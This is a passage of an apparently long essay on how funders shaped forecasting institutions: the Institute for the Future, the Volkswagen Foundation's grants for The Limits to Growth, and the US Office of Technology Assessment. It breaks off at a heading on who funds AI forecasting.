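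### Roy Amara and the subscribers

Roy Amara took over the institute in 1970, and it moved its base to California, south of San Francisco, in the early 1970s. His papers show that he was increasingly trying to reach corporations. In 1972 he was writing about national goals and the social responsibilities of business. He and a colleague, Andrew Lipinski, then wrote *Strategic Planning: Penetrating the Corporate Barriers* in 1974 and *Linking the Corporation to the Future* in 1977.

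In 1973 the institute launched Project AWARE, a multi-client study like the one Hudson had been selling to corporate subscribers. It produced a common set of data summaries and a separate executive overview for each company, with versions for Scott Paper, Lever Brothers and Monsanto. A corporate associates' program was issuing reports by 1979, and the institute later sold its general outlook to subscribers as the *Ten-Year Forecast*. As at Hudson, no single subscriber chose the research question, so the institute kept some of the freedom a grant would have given it.

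Most of the growth was in work for individual clients. The institute numbered its research reports in one series and its "special reports", most of them for clients, in another. The two series were about the same size at the beginning of the 1970s. The research series then grew by roughly three reports a year, from number 14 in October 1970, Helmer's *Report on the Future of the Future-State-of-the-Union Reports (Russell Sage)* (1970), to about number 60 by the start of 1985. The special reports grew by roughly fifteen a year, from number 21 in December 1971 to number 216 in 1984. This is a crude measure, because it counts titles rather than dollars, and because companies paid for some of the research reports while ARPA and the National Science Foundation paid for some of the special ones.

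### Shorter forecasts in closed files

The clients' questions were naturally about their own business. Monsanto, which made plastic bottles, asked in 1976 about the future of laws requiring deposits on drink containers. The next year it asked about government control of the raw materials for its chemicals, and whether changes in the words people use could predict social movements. In the late 1960s the institute's own program had included the future of the American family and of race relations, which few companies would pay to have studied for their own sake.

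The forecasts' time horizons became shorter on average. Much of the early public work looked thirty years ahead, to 2000. Banks wanted five years, makers of consumer goods wanted about ten, and a power company, whose plants last for decades, wanted twenty. An advantage of shorter forecasts is that people can check them sooner.

Checking the institute's forecasts also requires access to its reports. Stanford Libraries' *Institute for the Future* (2018) divides the collection into the institute's own reports, research under government grants or contracts, and research for private companies or organizations. The library has put most of the reports online but is withholding digital copies of the special reports for 75 years. Visitors can read those in its reading room but may not reproduce them. The institute released some client work before then by reissuing it in its research series, including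 foundation-funded special reports on colleges and a revised forecast of the American market for teletext, an early way of sending pages of text to television sets.

Baran's work for the ARPA project shows the problem with relying on selective release. After he died in 2011, the institute published an excerpt from his special report of December 1971, with impressive descriptions of services much like online shopping, news feeds and restaurant reservations. But the institute chose the excerpt as a tribute forty years after he wrote it, when it knew which ideas had worked, and an excerpt doesn't show how many of his other predictions failed. The institute also noted that many of the more sophisticated uses had arrived only in the decade before it published the excerpt. Another report that Baran finished in December 1971, on demand for such services in the home, covered the years 1970 to 1990.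 If he also expected the more sophisticated uses by 1990, he correctly predicted what people would want but expected it at least ten years too early.

### Connecticut and South Africa

Andersson calls the Connecticut work the institute's first big study. Helmer, Gordon and three colleagues developed forecasting methods for the state. Companion reports covered the state's issues and opportunities from 1970 to 2000 and a simulation game for trying out state policies. Some of these reports carry the initials CRC, probably for the Connecticut Research Commission, a state body. The work was very public, since it concerned a whole population over thirty years and the institute issued the main reports openly.

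However, no Connecticut residents took part in the Delphi study. Experienced forecasters acted out the values they presumed residents held. Helmer defended this sort of arrangement on principle, arguing in notes on race relations that experts "once removed" from a group would forecast more reliably than its members, whose emotional involvement would lead to wishful thinking. Public funding did not prevent the exclusion of residents, which had nothing to do with corporate money. The procedure also made the study hard to check even in 2000, because a survey of real residents could have been compared only with the forecasters' idea of them.

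In January 1976 Amara and Patricia Samuel completed *An Assessment of Some Political and Social Risks of Investment in South Africa* for the International Nickel Company of Canada. The client wanted to know about dangers to an investment, a narrower question than what would become of the country or what foreign investment would do to the Black majority living under apartheid. Events could soon help answer the client's question, because five months later police shot at schoolchildren protesting in Soweto and unrest spread across the country.

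The report is a very good test of forecasting, but anyone who wants to know whether Amara and Samuel foresaw trouble has to read it at Stanford. If the library counts the 75 years from the date of each report, this one will go online in 2051.

### Drift or discipline

The institute's founders were interested in business as well as public policy. Its own history, *What We Do*, describes the Ford grant as meant to take research methods into "the public and business sectors." An organization with decades of corporate clients has a reason to remember the grant that way, but the Conference Board's early support and the sale to Owens-Corning in 1969 support the account. The institute's subjects did change, from welfare and public order under the founders to cough syrup and liqueurs under their successors, and people who think it lost its way can cite that change as evidence.

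The other reading is that clients kept the institute useful. In its 1966 brochure, the institute promised to train decision makers so that they could "lead the course of events, rather than be led by them." On that view, an executive at Monsanto is as proper a reader as an official in Hartford, and more likely to act on a report because the company paid for it. The institute still describes itself in similar terms, as a nonprofit that businesses, governments and social organizations depend on for forecasts, custom research and training. Its clients also came back. Monsanto's name is on a dozen reports between 1973 and 1978, whereas the civil defense officials who bought Hudson's work had complained about much of it.

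Repeat business is good evidence that a client found the work helpful, but not that the forecasts were accurate. Monsanto hired the institute again in 1977 and 1978, long before anyone could check its forecasts for 1985 or 1990. Clients can judge at once whether a report is clear and whether a workshop got their managers talking, so they reward those qualities when they award contracts.

The institute's catalogue suggests that contracts gave its funders a great deal of influence over what it studied. No known staff complaint suggests that contracts also changed its findings, but checking this would require reading the special reports. The institute continued to study public issues, but this work came to depend on somebody outside the institute wanting it done. In the 1970s the National Science Foundation paid for work on bankruptcy reform, and the Arthur Vining Davis Foundations paid for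 a study of education for the elderly. In 1996 the institute reported on the collapse of California's health care safety net because the Kaiser Family Foundation had commissioned the report, which the state's poor patients could not have paid for themselves.

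## Did Volkswagen money compromise The Limits to Growth?

At Hudson and the Institute for the Future, whoever asked for a forecast usually paid for it too. The Club of Rome, a circle of businessmen, officials and scientists, commissioned *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that warned of a worldwide collapse within a hundred years, but the Volkswagen Foundation in Hanover paid most of the bill. Dennis and Donella Meadows did the work with a team of young researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Readers could suspect the influence of two carmakers, Volkswagen and Fiat, where the Club's leader, Aurelio Peccei, had made his career. Nothing known about the grant suggests that either company changed a finding. But the foundation helped decide what kind of study it would be, and the Club had a good idea of what the study would find before the main work began.

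### A club without a budget

Peccei joined Fiat in 1930 and had been on its board since 1950, according to *Die Grenzen des Wachstums. Pro und Contra* (Oltmans, 1974), a book of interviews about the study. He built up Fiat's business in Argentina, ran the office-machine maker Olivetti for a few years, and chaired a consultancy that worked on development projects in poorer countries. *The limits to growth and development?* (Melsted, Mody and colleagues, 2026) traces the Club's origins to this part of his career. In 1964 he helped set up ADELA, an investment company through which firms from Europe, North America and Japan each invested up to $500,000 in private businesses in Latin America. He was one of its four vice chairmen for the first ten years, so he was still promoting Latin American industry when *The Limits to Growth* came out.

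A speech Peccei gave at ADELA's opening reached Alexander King, head of science at the OECD, the rich countries' economic organization. The two men founded the Club in 1968, after a conference in Rome paid for by a foundation linked to the Agnelli family, which controlled Fiat. King described the Club as having no president, formal secretariat or budget, so it needed outside money for any large study.

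Peccei wanted the study to frighten people. Politicians had listened to him politely and done nothing, so he decided that the public needed "shock treatment". Seefried (2015), in *Zukünfte*, finds that he described problems in lurid terms throughout his writing of the period to argue for immediate planning. A sponsor who wants to alarm the public has an interest in the result, as does a carmaker who wants to sell cars.

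### The foundation and the carmaker

The West German government and the state of Lower Saxony set up the Volkswagen Foundation, which was not the charitable arm of the car company. Both had claimed the Volkswagen works after the Second World War, when its ownership was unclear. They settled the dispute by turning the works into a joint-stock company, selling 60 percent of the shares to the public and using the proceeds to endow a foundation for research, which began work in 1962. Each government kept 20 percent of the shares, whose dividends went to the foundation. The two governments, not the company, appointed the trustees who awarded the grants.

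Volkswagen's managers therefore had no authority over what the foundation paid for. But part of the foundation's income depended on Volkswagen's profits, so it had some stake in people continuing to buy cars.

Eduard Pestel, a professor of mechanics in Hanover, had a more obvious conflict of interest because he was both a trustee of the foundation and a member of the Club. He was promoting the project before the foundation had ruled on it, and in March 1970 he described its aims, cost and likely backers to the governing boards of Continental, the Hanover tire company.

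### Two grants and five different sums

Hasan Ozbekhan, a Turkish-born systems planner, wrote the Club's first proposal. He listed 49 "continuous critical problems" facing humanity and planned to use the Delphi method to work out how they affected one another. He wanted $900,000 for fifteen months' work at the Battelle Institute in Geneva, which had large computers.

On June 26, 1970, the trustees declined to fund the proposal as it stood. They agreed with its aims but doubted that anyone could carry it out. One referee objected that facts gathered in many places would not show how the problems were connected. There was also too little time to study every area in detail, so the results would rest mostly on what seemed plausible. The trustees asked for more German researchers, a firmer budget and a search for other funders. At Pestel's urging, they still gave the Club 200,000 marks for preparatory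 work.

That work took place at MIT under Jay Forrester, an engineer who had used computers to simulate companies and cities. Forrester declined to direct the full project and recommended his former student Dennis Meadows, who was not yet thirty. The Club applied again on October 19. Uekötter (2012) reports in *How To Rock the World. Limits to Growth and its Impact* that the sociologist Helga Nowotny later found plenty of skepticism in the foundation's internal files. Referees had doubted the method, the likely results and Meadows himself. The trustees approved 775,000 marks anyway in early November, on the condition that this was the last money the project would get.

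| Date | Decision | Marks | Dollars at the 1970 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1970 | Ozbekhan's $900,000 proposal declined | None | None |
| June 1970 | Preparatory work | 200,000 | About 55,000 |
| November 1970 | Main study | 775,000 | About 212,000 |
| Total | | 975,000 | About 266,000 |

Later accounts put the amount anywhere from $200,000 to nearly $1 million, apparently because people confused marks with dollars. A dollar was worth about 3.66 marks in 1970. Uekötter puts the cost at a little under a million marks, which matches the two grants together. Krull (2012), who ran the foundation, said in his *Welcome Address* to a conference on the book that the foundation had granted nearly a million dollars, but that figure seems to have been in marks. *How a book has been changing the world* (2022) gives about $800,000, probably the November grant with the same mistake. Mbewe, Wambua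 and Yusuf, in *History of the Club of Rome*, repeat a member's recollection that Pestel secured $200,000 in July 1970. The amount fits the November grant, but the date is closer to the first grant, which was for 200,000 marks.

### How a refusal helped choose the method

Historians disagree about why the Club dropped Ozbekhan's plan. Seefried (2011), in *Towards The Limits to Growth?*, writes that the Club's executive committee found the plan too complex and too slow. Melsted and colleagues think the foundation's refusal was the apparent reason. The two explanations are compatible, since the Club was in a hurry and had no money of its own.

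At the Club's meeting in Bern that June, while members argued about finance, Forrester offered them his own method. He told them to spend two weeks at MIT learning about it or not to bother coming. On the flight home he sketched a model of the world with five variables. When the members visited MIT in July, he showed them simulations in which growth ended in collapse at some point in the next century, whatever technical remedies he added. Pestel later recalled how strongly this had impressed Peccei. Ozbekhan turned down an offer to work with the MIT group, left the Club, and later called Meadows's model superficial.

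The foundation influenced the study's agenda, though probably not in a way a carmaker would have paid for. Its trustees asked for a more definite project that a team could finish on time. They never asked for a computer model, but Forrester had one nearly ready. As a result, the study mostly left out politics and social life, which Ozbekhan's approach would have covered explicitly. Pestel came to regret the omission.

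The Club also chose the MIT group after seeing what kind of answer its method gave, so nobody had to press Meadows for a gloomy result. Pestel, who had seen it too, was a trustee of the foundation that approved the main grant four months later. This resembles funder selection, except that the people who did most of the selecting did not provide the money.

The trustees had little leverage over the team once they had approved the grant. Their conditions covered staff, cost and feasibility, but not conclusions. They had also ruled out any further money, so the researchers could not win a renewal by pleasing them.

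### What the model said

The team's computer model, World3, linked population, food, industrial output, natural resources and pollution. More industry could raise food production, but it also used up resources and added pollution, which eventually reduced the food supply. The researchers based the model on growth between 1900 and 1970 and ran it forward. In the "standard run", which assumed no great change in how people behaved, population and industry grew past what the planet could support and then fell sharply within a century. Recycling and substitute materials did not prevent the collapse in the model. The book therefore called for a deliberate end to the growth of both population and industrial capital. Much of the later criticism concerned two simplifications. The model treated the world as a single unit, without separating rich countries from poor ones, and its economist critics complained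 that it ignored how rising prices encourage people to save or replace scarce materials.

### Rich men telling the poor to stop

The most damaging attack began before publication. In mid-1971 Meadows presented the model to about twenty Latin American scientists in Rio de Janeiro. Melsted and colleagues recount that the scientists replied that two thirds of humanity already lived with crises like those the model projected for the future. They said that holding the world in equilibrium would preserve its present inequalities and deny poorer countries the chance to develop. Carroll Wilson, an MIT professor in the Club, took the criticism seriously. He wrote to Peccei weeks before the book appeared that its implications for those countries were "very disturbing" and that the Club's rhetoric would make no difference.

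In West Germany, the left criticized the Club's membership. The writer Hans Magnus Enzensberger and the Marxist economist Gerhard Kade argued that a group of entrepreneurs could afford to question growth. Kade thought they did so to protect the wealth of the richer classes. When the German book trade gave the Club its Peace Prize in October 1973, left-wing groups demonstrated outside, according to the Humanistische Union's *Die Grenzen des Wachstums und die Systemfrage*.

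Others objected to the publicity. A headline in the journal *Science* that March called the book a "hard sell" for a computer's view of doomsday. The British magazine *The Ecologist* seems to have had advance copies, because it built on the book's arguments in January 1972, two months before publication. The team published its technical papers only in 1973, after politicians had been debating the conclusions for a year. This complaint is the easiest to check, and it is fair. Meadows had shown preliminary results to critics in Canada and Brazil, but the team did not rebuild the model in response, and other scientists had to judge a bestseller without the full technical details. The haste suited Peccei, who wanted the public to pay attention.

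The Volkswagen name did the book surprisingly little harm. In Seefried's account of its reception in West Germany and Britain, critics attacked the Club of Rome and its industrialists but not the Volkswagen Foundation, which paid for the study.

### Motives and models

Other critics did not question the Club's motives. A research group at the University of Sussex argued that the computer gave false authority to its programmers' assumptions, and one of the group's leaders, Christopher Freeman, called the result "Malthus with a Computer". The Oxford economist Wilfred Beckerman dismissed the book as "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense", chiefly because it neglected prices. Neither objection depended on who had paid for the study.

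The two kinds of attack soon became mixed up. Kade wrote the foreword to the German edition of the Sussex critique and used it to make his charge about the wealthier classes. German readers therefore read about the class interests of the model's sponsors before they reached the technical critique of its assumptions. Neither argument supports the other. Rich men may have liked the conclusion even if the resource estimates were right, and errors in those estimates would make The Limits to Growth wrong whatever its sponsors wanted.

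The Latin American charge about motives was mostly a criticism of the model, put in political terms. World3 had one population and one industrial sector for the whole planet, so it could not show rich countries slowing down while poor ones caught up, although the book mentioned the difference between them. Researchers at the Fundación Bariloche in Argentina built their own four-region model, and began by asking what would satisfy everyone's basic needs. They found that with the right policies from 1980, Latin America could reach that standard in the early 1990s, Africa by 2010 and Asia, with imported food, by 2020. But they assumed that a society without wasteful consumption would be compatible with its environment, which left out much of the problem that had worried Meadows.

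The Club's executive committee answered some of this in a commentary at the back of the book. It conceded that the model could hold only a few variables, gave too little weight to new technology and ignored social factors and regional differences. It also said that the richer nations bore the main responsibility for change and should help distribute wealth more fairly. King later argued that jobs depended on industry, so the immediate task was to change the kind of growth rather than to stop it. Since the Club published its disagreements in a separate commentary, it probably did not rewrite the report itself.

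The MIT team mainly defended its method. It cautioned that its graphs were "not exact predictions", but also wrote that a computer could trace the implications of its assumptions "without error". That is true of the arithmetic, but the assumptions could still be wrong. The Sussex group had this sort of remark in mind when it complained of "computer fetishism".

The foundation gave its own reply much later, in 2012, when it held a winter school and a symposium for the book's fortieth anniversary. The setting was friendly, and the Volkswagen Foundation's *Event report* lists Meadows among the keynote speakers. Krull told the students that an independent foundation had been willing to take a risk. Uekötter, speaking at the same winter school, said the Club and the Meadows team had been about as disinterested as anyone could be. That seems right about Volkswagen but too generous to the Club,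 whose founder had wanted a shock. Uekötter also mentioned that the book's figure for oil reserves came from the oil companies. If industry influenced the numbers, it probably did so through estimates like this one, which the researchers borrowed because they could not survey oil fields themselves.

### What would a carmaker have wanted?

*The Limits to Growth* went against the interests of Fiat, Volkswagen and a foundation that got part of its income from Volkswagen's dividends, which is strong evidence that nobody in the car industry dictated it. Carmakers want more buyers with more money, along with cheap steel and gasoline. The book called for an end to the build-up of industrial capital and a shift to activities that use few resources, such as education, art and music. By contrast, about a hundred companies paid to subscribe to Herman Kahn's optimistic view of growth.

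The test is less informative about the Club, because Peccei wanted to raise alarm. He also believed in planning on a world scale, led mainly by the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan, and a forecast of global collapse is a good argument for such planning. Even so, the book was not quite what the Club had wanted. The findings surprised many members, according to Melsted and colleagues. Pestel, who had done more than anyone to get the money, was disappointed with the book and began work on a more detailed model with the systems engineer Mihajlo Mesarovic.

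Kade answered the argument from interest by saying that people who are already rich gain when economic growth stops for everyone. But if the Club had called for faster growth, a critic could have said, with better reason, that this was what industrialists always wanted. Since self-interest could explain either conclusion, the Club's conclusion cannot be evidence for Kade's theory. Peccei's other work also counts against the theory, because he was helping to run a company set up to industrialize Latin America.

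### Who trusted it

The book sold about 12 million copies, and its admirers had little in common. Alan Cottrell, the British government's chief scientific adviser, considered Forrester's approach the most important development of its kind since Keynes. In West Germany, the book impressed Herbert Gruhl, a conservative member of parliament who wanted a strong state to restrict consumption, and Erhard Eppler, a Social Democrat who wanted democratic socialism. Even Robert Jungk, who had objected to military and corporate money in research on the future, welcomed computer simulation of alternative futures as a "breakthrough", though he disliked how the book treated the computer as an oracle. He and Enzensberger were both on the left and were judging the same industrialists' club, but Jungk already shared the book's doubts about growth.

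The Limits to Growth had not tried to predict prices, but later price changes affected its reputation more than any argument about its funding did. Many people took the oil shock of 1973 as proof that resources were running out, although an embargo and a cartel had caused it. When prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, as Uekötter describes, many observers decided that the book had been wrong.

The foundation's independence seems to have kept the carmaker from influencing the findings, but it won the book little trust from people who disliked the Club. They cared about who had commissioned the study, and the Club's support for its critics did not change this. The Club encouraged the Bariloche project from the start, paid for the feasibility study and commented on drafts, then left publication to the project's main funder, a Canadian development research center. The Argentine group still became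 known as the "anti-Club of Rome".

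## Did public funding protect the Office of Technology Assessment?

In 1972, the year *The Limits to Growth* came out, the US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment to study the effects of new technology. A board drawn equally from both parties supervised it. Congress funded the office every year out of the legislative budget, so it did not have to find clients, as the Hudson Institute did, or win over a foundation. But it depended on Congress alone for money, and Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

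### Advice from outside the executive branch

In the early 1960s Congress was voting on rockets, weapons and other programs that few of its members understood. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in 1963 that committees got their expert advice from the scientists who had thought up the programs and would spend the money if Congress approved them. Quarrels over a supersonic airliner and a missile defense system added to the distrust. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) finds that Congress created the office mainly because it wanted technical advice independent of the executive branch. Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat who introduced the first bills, also wanted early warning of environmental harm from technology. Critics who feared regulation called his idea "technology harassment", so he and his allies began to talk less about managing technology and more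 about informing Congress.

The original bill let the president appoint four members of the office's governing board. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, thought a president could sway enough of the other members to win any vote by seven to four. The House gave all the seats to members of Congress instead, then passed the bill by 256 to 118. The founders intended the office to be independent of the president but not of Congress.

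### How the office worked

The office's board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the two houses. The board appointed the director and could remove him. A committee chair or the board could request a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. According to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, the office also required the committee's senior minority member to agree, so that requests would not become too partisan, and the board had to approve each request before work began.

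A small staff team then wrote the report with help from an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, and outside reviewers criticized the drafts. The office consulted as many as 2,000 outsiders a year. A typical study took 18 to 24 months and cost around half a million dollars. Congress and the public received the finished report at the same time. It laid out several policy options and the likely consequences of each, but did not recommend one.

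The office produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other publications. In fiscal 1995 it had a budget of $21.97 million and 190 employees, according to *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. The budget was about one percent of what Congress spent on itself.

### Whose questions, whose answers

The board took control of the agenda at once. The founders had also created an advisory council, mostly of eminent outsiders, and the board was meant to consult it before approving any study. But the board's first chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, wanted a report on generic drugs to settle an argument before his health subcommittee. The council was not due to meet for another month, and the board went ahead without it. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975.

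In those years several board members also placed their own aides on the staff. In 1977 a Republican left the board, complaining that Kennedy had made it a "one-man operation". The next director, Russell Peterson, ended the placements. By his own account, when a senator threatened to halve the budget, Peterson replied that he would rather have half the budget and a credible organization. He then asked more than 5,000 outsiders for advice and drew up a list of long-range subjects, including water, food and population growth. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, a Republican on the board, objected to the discussion of contraception and accused Peterson of waste and ethical lapses. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half, having gained control over staffing but not over the choice of subjects.

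His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, surveyed committees every year about what they wanted. The founding law had asked for "early indications" of what technology might do, which is forecasting. But under Gibbons the office mostly answered questions that committees already had, such as whether polygraphs detect lies. It still took a longer view than most of Congress. One former employee said that it worked on slow, hidden problems while others dealt with urgent ones.

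Offering options instead of recommendations kept the office out of many fights, and both sides of a debate often quoted the same report. The office could still report blunt findings. It found no scientific support for using polygraphs to screen employees in its study of the test, and in 1988 Congress restricted employers' use of it. The office also assembled previously unpublished facts about drug companies' costs and profits, without taking a side. Some members found this approach frustrating, and one leading congressman told *The New York Times* that he needed "clear strategic advice" and not a list.

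A list of options can still be slanted. Former employees told The New Atlantis that 80 to 90 percent of the staff were Democrats. One said that when analysts disliked an idea, they found every valid technical reason it would be hard to do, but no evidence of the political or economic reasons for doing it. The slant arose because people with similar views had applied for the same jobs, not because anyone had paid for it. A board with equal numbers from each party did not change that.

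### The missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet missiles that opponents called Star Wars. Congress had to decide how much to spend on it, and the Pentagon, which would run the program, was the obvious source of advice. Bartlett had complained about this situation twenty years earlier.

The office hired the physicist Ashton Carter to examine whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could shoot down missiles. In a background paper of April 1984, he judged the chance of a defense that worked as advertised "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". Carter wrote the paper as a contractor, without the usual advisory panel. The Pentagon and the White House protested. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, questioned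 the office's fairness and suggested that it might have compromised national security. Hatch asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review the office's operations.

Experts from the missile defense program and the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory disputed the technical accuracy of Carter's paper. Gibbons asked three analysts to review it. They praised the paper and told him not to withdraw it, but Warner considered the reviewers unsympathetic to missile defense. Choosing reviewers gave Gibbons the same sort of influence that choosing a Delphi panel had given the organizers at RAND. According to Kunkle, the charge that the office had revealed secrets was unfounded.

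In 1985 the office published a full assessment. It was more thorough and more equivocal but still gave the system's supporters little hope. Congress then ordered another study by law. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) ran to about 900 pages in its classified version. The office now expected the system to destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles at best. Democrats used the finding to argue for a smaller program, and Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, called the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

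Critics could fairly complain about the procedure behind Carter's paper. The later reports went through much more review, yet Republicans were just as angry. Panels and reviewers could answer a charge of carelessness, but people who wanted the shield would still dislike the conclusion.

The reports are also some evidence that the office could withstand political pressure. Republicans held half the seats on its board and controlled the Senate until 1987, yet it continued to publish findings they disliked. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service history written for Congress, shows that the office's budget rose through these years and peaked in 1992, adjusted for inflation. A private client would probably have hired someone else. However, the findings went against the interests of only part of Congress, which funded the office, because many Democrats welcomed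 them. The office's reports on deregulation partly answer that objection, since they annoyed Democrats.

### The votes of 1995

In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years, after promising to cut Congress's own spending. By December their Senate leaders were proposing to close the office. Connie Mack of Florida, who chaired the Senate subcommittee in charge of the legislative budget, led the effort. Ron Packard of California chaired the equivalent subcommittee in the House.

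Republican leaders wanted to close the office as part of a $200 million cut to a $2.4 billion budget. Packard said that the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, and the auditors at the General Accounting Office could do the same work. Robert Walker, chairman of the House Science Committee, complained that reports arrived after Congress had made its decisions. AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995) reports that Mack objected to duplication and to studies that strayed from technology. He said he found no fault with the quality of the work. Republicans rarely mentioned bias in public, although The New Atlantis reports that many leading members and their staffs thought the office too liberal to keep funding.

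Every member of the Office of Technology Assessment's board defended the office, including the Republicans. Amo Houghton of New York, who was in line to chair the board, proposed cutting the office's budget to $15 million and moving its work to the Congressional Research Service.

| Date in 1995 | Decision | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| June 21 | House prefers Houghton's plan to a Democratic one | 228–201 |
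| June 21 | House rejects the plan by one vote | 213–214 |
| June 22 | House votes again and adopts the plan | 220–204 |
| July 20 | Senate sets aside a similar rescue | 54–45 |
| July 27 | Negotiators from both houses agree to close the office | None recorded here |

AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that Democrats accused Republican leaders of ignoring two members who were still trying to vote when the plan lost by one vote. After an uproar, the leaders agreed to cancel the result and vote again. A later Congressional Research Service history records the plan as defeated, but it was defeated only in the canceled vote.

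Hatch was one of the sponsors of the Senate effort to save the office. He had helped drive out one director and had asked for an ethics review under the next, but he had also served on the office's board and seen its work firsthand. Harry Reid, a Democrat, was on the other side. *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a report by COSSA, an association of social scientists, quotes him calling the office "a luxury".

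Congress set aside $3.6 million for the shutdown, and the office closed on September 29. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) described employees packing boxes while rushing to finish reports, some of which they could distribute only as photocopies. They had to abandon a study of how to protect against terrorists and small states that acquired weapons of mass destruction.

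### Respect without a constituency

In the best-known explanation, *The Death of an Agency* (1998), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that Republicans chose to close the office because it had a tiny budget, little public visibility and no constituency. Closing it let them look serious about spending without offending any powerful group. Bimber's earlier book connected the way experts behave with the institution they serve. An office that answers to two rival parties has good reason to avoid taking sides, but then neither party has much reason to fight for it. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) draws on Bimber to argue that neutrality left the office with few enemies but nobody who would protect it when the cuts came.

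Saving money explains very little of the decision to close the office. Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee, pointed out that the bill was already $26 million under its spending limit. Congress could have kept the office at its full $22 million and stayed $4 million under the limit. The General Accounting Office, with a budget of $449 million, accepted a 25 percent cut and asked only for two years to make it. That cut would save about $112 million, five times the Office of Technology Assessment's entire budget, but it would not let anyone announce that an agency had closed. This fits Bimber's account well.

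The office really was slow, and its last director, Roger Herdman, was already trying to fix this. But critics proposed the National Academies, the country's leading scientific advisory body, as one of the replacements, and its studies often took longer. The charge that the office duplicated others' work was also weak. The Senate Appropriations Committee wanted to close the office but objected to moving its work to the Congressional Research Service, because it thought their methods were so different that a merger would substantially harm the service. Kunkle adds that by avoiding controversy the office had come to resemble the research service more than its founders intended, which made the charge of duplication easier to believe.

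The strongest rival explanation is that Republicans closed the office in revenge for the missile reports. Granger Morgan, an engineer who once worked there, thinks the reports helped make it a target for Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House. Mack's denial is weak evidence against this, because Republicans who wanted revenge had a reason not to say so. But Republicans had controlled the Senate when the first two reports appeared and had not closed the office then, and Hatch, who had been among the angriest, tried to save it. Some leaders may have wanted to close the office out of resentment, and may have been able to do so at little political risk because it lacked a constituency.

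Bimber's argument needs two qualifications. First, the office had plenty of defenders inside Congress, but no one outside who would punish members for closing it. It won its last vote in the House, and the votes of five more senators would have saved it in the Senate. Second, it had dealt mainly with committee chairs and senior members, so the large class of newcomers elected in 1994 hardly knew it existed. A rule that let junior members request studies might have helped without making the office less neutral.

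Neutrality also does not fully explain the office's closure. The Congressional Budget Office, which Congress created two years after the Office of Technology Assessment to estimate the cost of bills, also had to serve both parties, and it survived. Congress needs its estimates to pass a budget, but could pass bills without a technology assessment. Cato Unbound suggests that a less neutral office might have survived with the support of one party. That seems unlikely in 1995, because the party most likely to support it had just lost control of both houses. Peterson's attempt at a bolder program had nearly closed the office in 1979, and Gibbons's caution probably kept it open for another sixteen years.

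It also mattered whether the public money had to be approved each year. The Volkswagen Foundation, though created by governments too, had an endowment and did not need this approval. Congress stopped appropriating money for the Office of Technology Assessment without repealing the law that created it. Any government could do the same to an AI evaluator that depends on a yearly budget.

### Private and public successors

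During the debate Packard suggested that the work could be privatized. *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, by Coates, examined that question. Some former employees founded a private Institute for Technology Assessment to continue the office's mission, but it was short-lived. The most likely reason is that it could use the office's methods but did not have Congress as its customer. It had no appropriation, no committees entitled to request its work and no board of legislators to vouch for it. Private clients could have funded it, but Herdman had already warned that advice from private bodies would reflect their own agendas, according to Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*.

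Despite their far stronger reputation, the National Academies had trouble replacing the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress usually paid for their studies through an executive agency, which could take six to nine months to arrange a contract and might not want the study. Requests from Congress rose from about 22 in a typical two-year session to 59 in 1997–98, then returned to the old level by 2001–02.

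The General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gradually took over some of the OTA's work. It ran a trial technology assessment in 2002 on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, and had published 16 assessments by early 2020. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics unit with 49 people and planned to expand it to as many as 140, depending on demand. Duffany (2025), in *Bring back the OTA*, quotes a September 2025 GAO statement that it had published close to 40 technology assessments since 2019, along with short explainers on subjects such as AI agents.

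The unit is part of GAO, which Congress relies on for audits, so it is harder to single out for cuts than the old office was. But cuts to GAO as a whole could still affect it. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by 49 percent, and the agency's head warned that he would have to curtail investment in science and technology. Critics also doubt that auditors, who mostly review what agencies have done, are the right people to look ahead.

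Supporters of the old office have been trying to revive it almost since it closed. In 2004 the House voted 252 to 115 against a proposal to create a similar center inside GAO. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to restart the office, less than a fifth of its last full budget after adjusting for inflation, but the final law left the money out. The same year Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to rename and modernize the office, which 50 Democrats and one Republican cosponsored. When he tried again in the next two Congresses, he had 31 cosponsors and then 11, all Democrats. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million in the fiscal 2026 budget, and no Republicans joined them. Even some people who want the office back worry that an agency requested by only one party would begin without the bipartisan support the original had in 1972.

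## Who pays for AI forecasting and trend measurement?

Congress was the only funder of the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed when Congress stopped funding it. Epoch AI depends almost as heavily on one source, a private fortune. Most groups that forecast or measure AI rely on grants from the same few donors. Some also sell research, but they disclose little about how much they earn from it.

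### The donors

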